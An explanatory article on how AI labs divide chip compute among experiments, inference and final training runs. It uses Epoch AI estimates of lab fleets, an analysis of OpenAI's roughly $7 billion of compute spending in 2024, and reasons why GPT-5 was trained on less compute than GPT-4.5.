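# How AI labs divide compute between experiments, inference and the final training run

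## What a lab uses its chips for, and how a bigger total can leave the largest run no bigger

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, do nearly all their work on specialised chips, which they own or rent by the hundred thousand. The chips' capacity to do arithmetic is called compute. Labs use it for experiments, which show researchers which ideas work; for inference, which means running a trained model, mostly to answer customers; and for the final training run, the long computation that produces the version of a model the lab releases. All three draw on the same stock of chips, and a chip being used for inference cannot be used for training at the same time. Labs seldom publish how they divide their compute among these uses.

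Between 2023 and 2025, the growth in a lab's stock of chips was a very poor guide to how much larger its next training run would be. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates these stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would have the same computing power. By its estimates, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase in two years.

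The training compute for OpenAI's flagship model did not keep pace with the company's total compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Across the industry, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at a third of their theoretical speed, could have done that much arithmetic in about ten days.

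The other leading labs grew quickly too. These are Epoch AI's median estimates, in H100-equivalents:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
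| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. OpenAI's is the most reliable, because its finance chief, Friar (2026), disclosed the electrical capacity behind it in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion, which assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, and divides by the power each type draws. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills is nearly the same for the end of 2025 (1.64 million) but higher for the end of 2024 (506,000), which would make the growth in 2025 a little over threefold instead of four and a half.

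Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For Google and Meta, it is hard to estimate how many of the parent company's chips go to the AI lab and how many to advertising, recommendations or outside customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of Google's working chips. The SpaceXAI figure is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement, which is a trivial difference compared with the other uncertainties. The ranking is therefore uncertain, especially at the top, but the growth is not, since every one of these fleets at least tripled in a year on the median estimates.

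### What the chips are doing

The smallest jobs are the most numerous. To test whether a different mixture of training data would help, a researcher trains two small models that differ only in the mixture and compares them. This is an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component of a training recipe to measure its effect. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to check a promising result by repeating the comparison at larger sizes. Training a model with ten times the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute.

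When a recipe looks good, the lab tests it in a derisking run, a smaller run meant to expose problems before the final training run begins. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who describes such experiments as a way to make sure the method is right before betting a large amount of compute on it.

A small share of jobs can use most of a cluster's chip time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) covers several months of work on 800 H100s by a single project that adapted existing language models to Japanese medicine. Jobs on 17 or more machines were 3.3% of the total but used 73% of the chip time, while jobs on a single eight-chip machine were 77% of the total and used 1.8%. In 2023, the skew was greater in one of the two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters that *Characterization of Large Language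 Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers, where pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94% of chip time.

Final training runs may take up less of the chip time than large jobs do, because a large job can be an experiment. The Shanghai figure covers all pretraining for a series of models, whether or not a run led to a release. On the Japanese cluster, the large jobs tried out various datasets and starting models, and jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the chip time. Konishi and colleagues explain that users set a generous maximum length and stop a run once it has converged or stopped being useful. Outsiders find it hard to estimate how labs divide their compute partly because a job's size is a poor guide to its purpose.

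Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data while thousands of chips work in sync for weeks or months. GPT-4 took around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. Some of the text may be synthetic data, which an existing model writes for training. A lab that keeps only the best 10 of every 100 samples has to generate all 100, so generating the data can take much more compute than producing only the samples it keeps.

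Post-training then shapes the pretrained model, and since late 2024 much of it has been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm updates it based on how the attempts score. Each RL step has a generating phase, which is inference, and an updating phase. Generation is slow because a few attempts run far longer than the rest, and the chips that finish early wait for them. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured generation at 50–76% of the time in each step, with the generating chips idle for 17–57% of that phase. *TIDE* (2026) calculated that 17–40% of the chip time in a step is lost to idle and inefficient chips. These figures come from research set-ups, and a large lab can recover part of the lost time by letting the phases overlap. How much the leading labs recover is not public.

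Labs also train models they never release, and mid-sized models they sell alongside the flagship. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and announced it, but never released it. OpenAI sold GPT-4o mini alongside GPT-4o. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, and the final-run share is the fraction of it that goes to the final training runs of *released* models of any size. The rest of R&D compute is experiment compute, which includes Behemoth's training despite its scale. Because the final-run share covers many models, it can hold steady while the flagship's share of R&D compute shrinks.

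The remaining compute runs finished models. Some of this work is internal, such as testing each new version, generating data and helping the lab's engineers write code. Whether an engineer's coding assistant counts as R&D or as inference depends on who does the accounting. The rest serves customers, and the lab can't control when their requests arrive. Friar writes that OpenAI trains on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, so the two pools of chips are not perfectly interchangeable. She also says that OpenAI commits to capacity years ahead and that capacity at times runs ahead of usage, which leaves chips idle. Labs would like to use that idle time, and *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that runs the generating phase of RL on chips that otherwise serve customers. Epoch AI's fleet estimates count every chip available to a lab as in use, even when it is idle.

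### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Compute is reported in four main units. Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on real numbers as a computer stores them. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, however much computation it does. Dollar figures are usually GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price. The size of a fleet is measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI bases on a theoretical peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is half that, so converting a fleet's size into FLOP with the wrong figure gives a result off by a factor of two.

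For a language model there is a shortcut to the FLOP count, and it comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token (a word or a piece of one), the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which is the cost of inference. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. Hence the two rules of thumb:

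- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token processed

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the training rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rules leave out a term that grows with the length of the text a model processes, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Within these limits, serving a model has taken as much arithmetic as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on.

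When a model's parameter or token count is unknown, its training compute can be estimated from the hardware as number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. Utilisation (also called MFU) is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the work achieves. For a model that needed 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It accepts an error of 30% either way. Its definition of cumulative training compute includes the compute used to generate privately held synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded, but excludes exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the lab discards. A lab could therefore report its training compute to the regulator in full without revealing anything about most of its experiments.

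Most of the difficulty in this arithmetic comes from utilisation, which is lower than people expect and easy to confuse with how much of the time a chip is busy. On the Japanese cluster, the median job on 17 to 32 machines kept its chips busy 98% of the time, but the same machines reached only 36–41% of their peak rate in a benchmark that trains a model the size of GPT-3. The median small job kept its chips busy only about 20% of the time, because much of its work was preparing data or waiting for storage.

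Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate a run's cost by dividing its FLOP by the chip's peak speed times utilisation, which gives GPU-hours, and multiplying by the price per GPU-hour. For pretraining, they assume 15–35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3. A run of 10^25 FLOP on chips as fast as the H100 would then cost between $12 million and $56 million. They assume lower utilisation for RL, but their article gives the range as 5–20% in the text and 1–10% in the appendix.

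RL shows why the adjustment is needed. If a lab trains once on every token it generates, generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and updating on it takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. But in the *TAILROLL* measurements, generation took half to three-quarters of the time. That implies the generating phase does arithmetic at between a third and a tenth of the rate of the updating phase.

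So a lab's final training run can take very different shares of its dollars and its FLOP. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the run takes 10% of the lab's R&D chip time at 35% utilisation, while the rest of R&D averages 15%. The run then accounts for about 21% of the R&D arithmetic. Denain and Wu expect the run's share of arithmetic to exceed its share of spending, since experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. But a final run with a lot of RL might average only 10% utilisation, which would reduce its share of the arithmetic to about 7%, below its share of spending. Nobody outside the labs can say which case is the usual one, so a percentage of spending shouldn't be treated as a percentage of FLOP.

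### How the largest run can shrink while the total grows

The size of the largest run follows from a simple identity:

largest run = total compute × R&D share × that run's share of R&D

If all the quantities are in FLOP, the result needs no adjustment. If the shares are in dollars or chip time, it must be multiplied by the ratio of the run's utilisation to the fleet's average utilisation.

A hypothetical lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year, from 100 units to 400. The lab gains many customers, and the share of compute used for R&D falls from 70% to 50%. Researchers also have more ideas to test, and the largest run's share of R&D compute falls from 8% to 2%. That run gets 100 × 0.70 × 0.08 = 5.6 units in the first year and 400 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 4 units in the second, so it shrinks to about 0.7 of its former size. Meanwhile, inference grows from 30 units to 200, and the rest of R&D grows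 from about 64 units to 196.

The two shares do very unequal amounts of work in this example. With the R&D share at 50% and the run still at 8% of R&D, the run would have grown almost threefold. For customers alone to cancel the fourfold growth, they would have had to push the R&D share down to 17.5%. Nothing so drastic happened at OpenAI, where R&D took nearly three-quarters of the compute spending that Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and roughly half in 2025. If the flagship run did not grow, most of the explanation has to lie inside R&D. (Utilisation could contribute as well. If the invented lab's second run relied more on RL and its utilisation fell from 35% to 20%, with the fleet's average unchanged, the run would come out at 0.4 of its old size.)

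Total compute in the identity means chip-hours over a period, but the published fleet figures are chip counts on 31 December. A fleet growing as fast as OpenAI's is well below its year-end size for most of the year, so using the year-end count would overstate its total compute. If OpenAI's fleet grew smoothly in 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the year-end number.

Annual shares also don't show how much of the fleet a run occupies while it lasts. A run that uses 10% of a year's compute in three months occupies 40% of a constant fleet during those months. If the fleet quadruples steadily over the year, the same run occupies about 72% of the available chips in the first quarter or 26% in the last. A lab can spread the work over more months, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But if a run lasts too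 long, its chips and methods are out of date by the time it ends, and Epoch AI expects this source of growth could end around 2027.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that at the start of 2025, a training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible". The article cites an estimate that inference took 44% of the company's compute. Together, the run and inference would have left about 6% for all of OpenAI's experiments.

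Deliveries and construction also limit the size of a run. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A run is also most efficient with all its chips on one site, so a lab with plenty of chips in total may still have no single site large enough for a bigger run.

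## OpenAI in 2024: where seven billion dollars of compute went

Epoch AI made the best-known attempt to measure how a leading lab divides its compute. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending. OpenAI owned very few AI chips at the time and rented its compute from Microsoft, so its cloud spending is a reasonable measure of its total compute.

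### From a fundraising document to $5 billion of R&D

In September 2024, journalists saw financial documents that OpenAI had sent to potential investors while trying to raise several billion dollars. Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* that the company expected about $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of roughly $5 billion in 2024, and that the documents didn't fully explain several large expenses. Epoch AI took its spending figures from press reports on OpenAI's finances: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years".

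Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts. If OpenAI paid $2 billion for research compute in 2024 and spread it over two years, only $1 billion would appear in that year's figures. The reports didn't give the number of years, so Epoch AI assumed two and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The total is $5 billion for R&D compute, or $6.8 billion including inference.

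Epoch AI's $2 billion is probably too high, even if the two-year schedule is right. Doubling the $1 billion charge is exact only if the charge includes nothing from earlier years, but a two-year schedule would normally put half of 2023's research compute spending in the 2024 figures too. If OpenAI spent half as much on research compute in 2023 as in 2024, the charge corresponds to about $1.3 billion spent in 2024, and R&D compute comes to $4.3 billion.

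### What the final runs cost

Epoch AI priced the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware for this model than about its FLOP count, so it worked from the hardware. It believes that OpenAI used Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, whose size it estimated partly from satellite images, and that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Its low and high estimates (the 10th and 90th percentiles) were:

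- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour

The cost is the number of chips × days × 24 × the price per GPU-hour. The geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, is a sensible midpoint for a range whose upper end is a multiple of its lower end. It gives about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, so the run took 185 million GPU-hours and cost $392 million, which rounds to $400 million. Ordinary midpoints (70,000 chips, 127.5 days and $2.25) would give $482 million, which is $90 million more.

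The run costs $130 million if all three inputs are at their low ends and $1.19 billion if all are at their high ends. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they vary independently and each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is an 80% chance that the cost is between about $200 million and $750 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted the estimates to dollars using standard assumptions about utilisation and price. The costs below use the geometric midpoint of each range, though the ranges are wide, and assume H100s at 30% utilisation and $2.12 an hour.

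| Models | Training compute, low to high | Middle value (FLOP) | Cost at the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 | $44 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1–10 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| Sora Turbo, which generates video | 1–100 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | $20 million |
| o-series (o1, o3-mini and related reasoning models) | 1–30% of the compute of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.4 × 10^24 | $3 million |
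| Others, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | 2.2 × 10^24 | $4 million |

The o-series costs little here because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built these models by further training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose training Epoch had already counted. The table totals just under $80 million. That agrees with the restatement by Denain and Wu, who later applied the same method to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They put OpenAI's final-run share at 9.6%, or $480 million, and subtracting GPT-4.5's $400 million leaves $80 million.

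One run makes up five-sixths of the total, so errors in the guesses for the others matter little. The range for Sora Turbo spans a factor of a hundred, but even a cost at the top of that range, about $200 million, would raise the final-run share only to 13%.

### How far the 10% can move

The years of amortisation were Epoch AI's guess, so they are the natural thing to vary first. With the final runs held at $480 million, the share changes as follows:

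| Treatment of the $1 billion research figure | R&D compute | Final-run share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it out and count only the training figure | $3 billion | 16% |
| Take it at face value | $4 billion | 12% |
| Double it (two years) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Quadruple it (four years) | $7 billion | 6.9% |

Even with no research compute, the final runs account for only a sixth of what OpenAI expected to spend on training. The four-year amortisation case is hard to believe because it would require $8.8 billion of compute spending in 2024. OpenAI's $5 billion loss on $3.7 billion of revenue implies total costs of about $8.7 billion. Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* quotes a report from the news site The Information that OpenAI expected 60–80% of each year's spending to go to training or running models. For 2024 that would be $5.2 billion to $7 billion, and Epoch AI's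 total of $6.8 billion is near the top of this range.

For final training runs to make up half of a $5 billion R&D budget, Epoch AI would have to have missed another $2 billion of them, equivalent to five runs the size of GPT-4.5. With a $4 billion budget, it would have to have missed about four. Five such runs would have taken about 950 million GPU-hours. That is half of the roughly 1.9 billion chip-hours OpenAI's fleet could have supplied in 2024 if it grew smoothly from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents over the year. Each missing run would also have had to produce a model that OpenAI released. Denain and Wu leave out models that a company trained and served to customers without a public release, but they expect that these involved only a little extra training on the same base models.

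Errors in the runs Epoch AI did count could move the share further. If every input for GPT-4.5 is at its high end, and every other model is at the top of its range at $3 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost $1.8 billion, which is 37% of $5 billion or 46% of $4 billion. Halving the utilisation of the other models as well would bring the final runs to about half of the $5 billion budget. Final runs would therefore be the majority only if many unlikely assumptions held at once, but a share of 15% or 20% would require much less.

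Calculating the final runs' share in GPU-hours also gives a higher figure. Using the middle values, the final runs for GPT-4.5 and the other released models took about 220 million GPU-hours. If R&D took up 74% of the fleet's time, the same as its share of the fleet's cost, it used about 1.4 billion GPU-hours, and the final runs were 16% of that. With Epoch AI's alternative estimate of the fleet, 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, the share falls to 14%.

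The two methods give different results because they imply different prices per chip-hour. Spread over 1.9 billion chip-hours, $6.8 billion is about $3.60 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the $2.12 in the GPT-4.5 calculation. Older chips may explain much of the gap. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a summary of reporting by The Information in mid-2024, put Microsoft's charge to OpenAI at about $10.30 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, or $1.29 per GPU. If those were A100s, which have a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, OpenAI was paying about $4.10 per H100-equivalent hour. GPT-4.5 ran on newer chips that did more arithmetic per dollar, so its share of the spending understates its share of the computing. Alternatively, Epoch AI may have priced the run too low.

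### Timing, projections and Microsoft's own customers

A lab pays for most of a model's training months before the release. Epoch AI therefore compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with the models the company released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The result depends on this three-month shift because it brings in GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Without the shift, the final runs would total roughly $80 million, less than 2% of R&D spending. Including GPT-4.5 is clearly right if OpenAI trained it between May and September 2024.

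The rule works less well for the smaller models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it may have paid for part of the training in 2023. It released the finished version of o3 in April 2025, just outside the window, but had announced a preview in December 2024 and must have done some of the training by then. At the prices above, these cases change the total by tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the uncertainty about GPT-4.5.

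The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter, usually the largest in a fast-growing company, were projections. In a later leak of OpenAI's inference bills, the final three months made up 39% of the year's total. If R&D compute followed the same pattern and the projection for that quarter was up to 25% too high or too low, OpenAI spent between $4.5 billion and $5.5 billion on R&D compute, and the final-run share would be between 8.7% and 10.7%.

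Microsoft also licensed OpenAI's models and ran them for its own customers in its Copilot products and Azure cloud service. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion excludes this inference, which it describes as probably significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own, since OpenAI's products reportedly earned more. Including it would not change the final-run share, which is calculated from R&D compute alone, but it would raise inference's share of the combined compute. If Microsoft's inference had cost as much as OpenAI's, that share would rise from 26% to 42%.

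### Later leaks and the size of the inference bill

The $1.8 billion for inference is the least certain of the reported figures, because other reports put it about twice as high. In July 2024, The Information estimated OpenAI's inference costs for the year at $4 billion. It based the estimate on a person with knowledge of the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft, who said that the cluster was equivalent to 350,000 A100s and that about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2024).

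The Information's estimate of $4 billion may have come from the price of $10.30 per server. At that price, renting 350,000 GPUs for a year costs $3.95 billion, but renting only the 290,000 that were running ChatGPT costs $3.3 billion. The estimate therefore seems to cover the entire cluster, including the sixth of it that was used for something else.

*Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published by the blogger Zitron in November 2025, used leaked documents on OpenAI's use of Azure to put its 2024 inference bill at $3.77 billion, with spending rising from $547 million in the first quarter to $1.47 billion in the fourth. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft confirmed the figures. Zitron also inferred OpenAI's revenue from its payments to Microsoft and argued that the reported revenue was much too high. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out that audited accounts later proved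 him wrong about the revenue.

The mistake doesn't discredit the inference bills. According to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, the payments to Microsoft were net of money that Microsoft sent back, so revenue calculated from them is only a minimum.

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2024 was $2.65 billion. The figure comes from audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells, and for OpenAI it should include much of the cost of answering customers. If both leaks are right, at least $1.1 billion of the Azure inference bill must appear elsewhere in the accounts. All sales and marketing spending was $1.11 billion, so OpenAI probably booked some of the inference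 as R&D. That could be models generating training data or researchers testing new versions, though neither leak contains a breakdown.

The original $1.8 billion could also be correct if it covers only paying users. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for those users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* relays a report that this margin was about 35% in January 2024 and 52% at the end of that year. On revenue of $3.7 billion, those margins imply a cost of between $1.8 billion and $2.4 billion. The measure leaves out the compute used by people who paid nothing, who were most of ChatGPT's users, so $3.77 billion could still be correct for all inference.

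If the higher inference figure is added to $5 billion of R&D, OpenAI's total compute spending was $8.8 billion, and R&D was 57% of it instead of 74%. The final run's share of R&D compute doesn't change. If the $6.8 billion total is right, the extra inference spending has to come out of R&D, which leaves $3 billion for R&D and makes the final run's share of it 16%.

The audited accounts give an upper limit for R&D compute. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2024 was $7.81 billion, which includes salaries and other costs as well as compute. If $7 billion of that was compute, as it would be under four-year amortisation, about $800 million would be left for the researchers and all other costs. The Information had guessed that OpenAI's whole staff cost $1.5 billion. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of the R&D expense, and the same proportion of the 2024 figure would be $4.3 billion. That would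 make the final training run's share 11%, but this is a rough check because OpenAI had begun to use other cloud companies by 2025.

### What the other $4.5 billion may contain

Epoch AI subtracted the cost of the final runs to get about $4.5 billion of other R&D compute, but it has no direct evidence of how OpenAI used it. The $4.5 billion certainly includes small experiments and ablations. It also includes the derisking runs for GPT-4.5, any large run that failed, synthetic data generation, and models that OpenAI trained and decided not to release. Idle time is included too, because rented chips cost money even when nothing is running.

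Some of the money went towards later products. The remainder includes any final training run that was in progress in December 2024 for a model released after March 2025. This could be a sizeable amount because OpenAI was growing fast. Epoch AI cites projections that the company would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Part of the remainder may not be compute, since the mid-2024 report described the $3 billion as the cost of training models "and data", which could include payments to data suppliers.

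Summaries of the estimate have often treated the remainder as research. Aigazine's *OpenAI spent $7B on compute in 2024* describes "a sprawling web of experiments, failed prototypes, and exploratory research". Epoch AI's year-end review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), goes further than Epoch AI's original estimate and states that OpenAI used most of its 2024 fleet for experiments, not for inference or training runs. But the remainder also includes training runs for unreleased models. Excluding those runs, experiments would have to cost more than $3.4 billion to be most of a $6.8 billion total. Three unreleased or abandoned runs the size of GPT-4.5 would be enough to bring them below that.

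In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a critic objected to reading the estimate as evidence of spending on fundamental research, meaning risky, speculative work that may take years to produce results, as opposed to work that a company can soon turn into a product. The critic also asked whether the unreleased models included GPT-5, and how many partial or complete training runs OpenAI does to produce one model.

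Nobody outside OpenAI can answer these questions, and the answers affect how to interpret the 10%. If OpenAI had made one full-scale attempt at GPT-4.5, abandoned it and started again, the model would have cost $800 million to train. Under Epoch AI's method, $400 million would still count as the final run and the other $400 million as experiments. Developing the released models could have cost several times as much as their final runs, even if none of the extra money went to basic research.

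What the remainder was spent on also affects how cheaply a competitor could follow. Denain and Wu argue that if most R&D spending is exploration, a company that learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. That applies to failed experiments, which the competitor can skip, but less well to synthetic data, which it would have to generate itself or obtain from someone else's model.

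## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5: a flagship trained on less compute

According to Epoch AI, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10^27 if the pattern had continued. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5's release, forecast half of that, 10^27 FLOP, costing around $2 billion.

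GPT-5 fell far short of both figures. The hardware assumed in the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 would perform roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation. If GPT-5 was trained on less than that, it used less than a fifth of the compute that the AI Futures Project expected. OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for either model.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because improving a model with reinforcement learning now took much less compute than improving it with more pretraining, but OpenAI couldn't yet do enough reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

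### How reinforcement learning uses chips

An RL step begins with a batch of tasks, such as programming problems that come with tests. The model writes several attempts at each task, often thousands of tokens long. Each attempt gets a score, for example from a program that runs the tests or another model that grades the answer. In a common version of the method, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with above-average scores for their task become more likely and the others less likely. The chips that generate attempts then load the new weights, and the next step begins.

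Writing the attempts takes up much of the chip time because the chips spend most of it reading memory rather than doing arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the active weights from its memory. If a model with 50 billion parameters, at one byte each, runs on a single H100, reading the weights takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip would have to write around 300 attempts at once, using each read of the weights for all of them. But it must also hold the working data for every attempt in memory, which limits how many it can run together, and that number falls as the shorter attempts finish.

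RL also needs many experiments to settle choices such as how many attempts to make per task, how to weight their scores, which tasks to drop and how outdated the weights on the chips generating the attempts may be. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured the effects of these choices in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's test scores as its compute grew. The curve separates the score at which a method levels off from how quickly the method approaches it.

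Some of the choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that ran only short tests could pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and checked it by changing one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. That run used at most a quarter of the study's compute. The model was small by commercial standards, and a lab that wanted the same confidence about a much larger one would need to use more compute for every test.

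### Why a smaller model was the better bet

Until around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New RL methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth.

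Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth. Epoch AI based the tenfold reduction in pretraining on limited data and warns that it depends on the benchmark. The dollar figures aren't estimates of what either model cost, and $200 million is half of Epoch AI's central figure for GPT-4.5.

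Capability scores support the idea that RL yielded large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The two had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any RL, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. The similar losses also fit Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built the o-series on GPT-4o.

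Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the same change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't scale post-training further. In the illustration, a lab that saved $180 million on pretraining could have raised its post-training spending 91-fold and ended up with a much better model for the price of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months, and at that pace a 91-fold increase takes about eight months. GPT-5 came out eleven months after the first reasoning model, so something else must have held post-training back. Epoch AI names three constraints.

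One is the cost of testing RL on a large model, which can be roughly gauged from list prices. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. If the cost of running the models also differed by 10 to 15 times, a budget for 100 RL experiments on GPT-4o would have paid for only seven to ten on GPT-4.5. Small models can't replace all of these tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some innovations, including the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), bring larger gains at larger scale. It gives the need to test whether algorithms scale as a reason most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments.

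OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had consistently beaten its own at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A new pretraining run would have taken several months, and post-training would have come after that. The remaining constraint was high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect.

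Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025.

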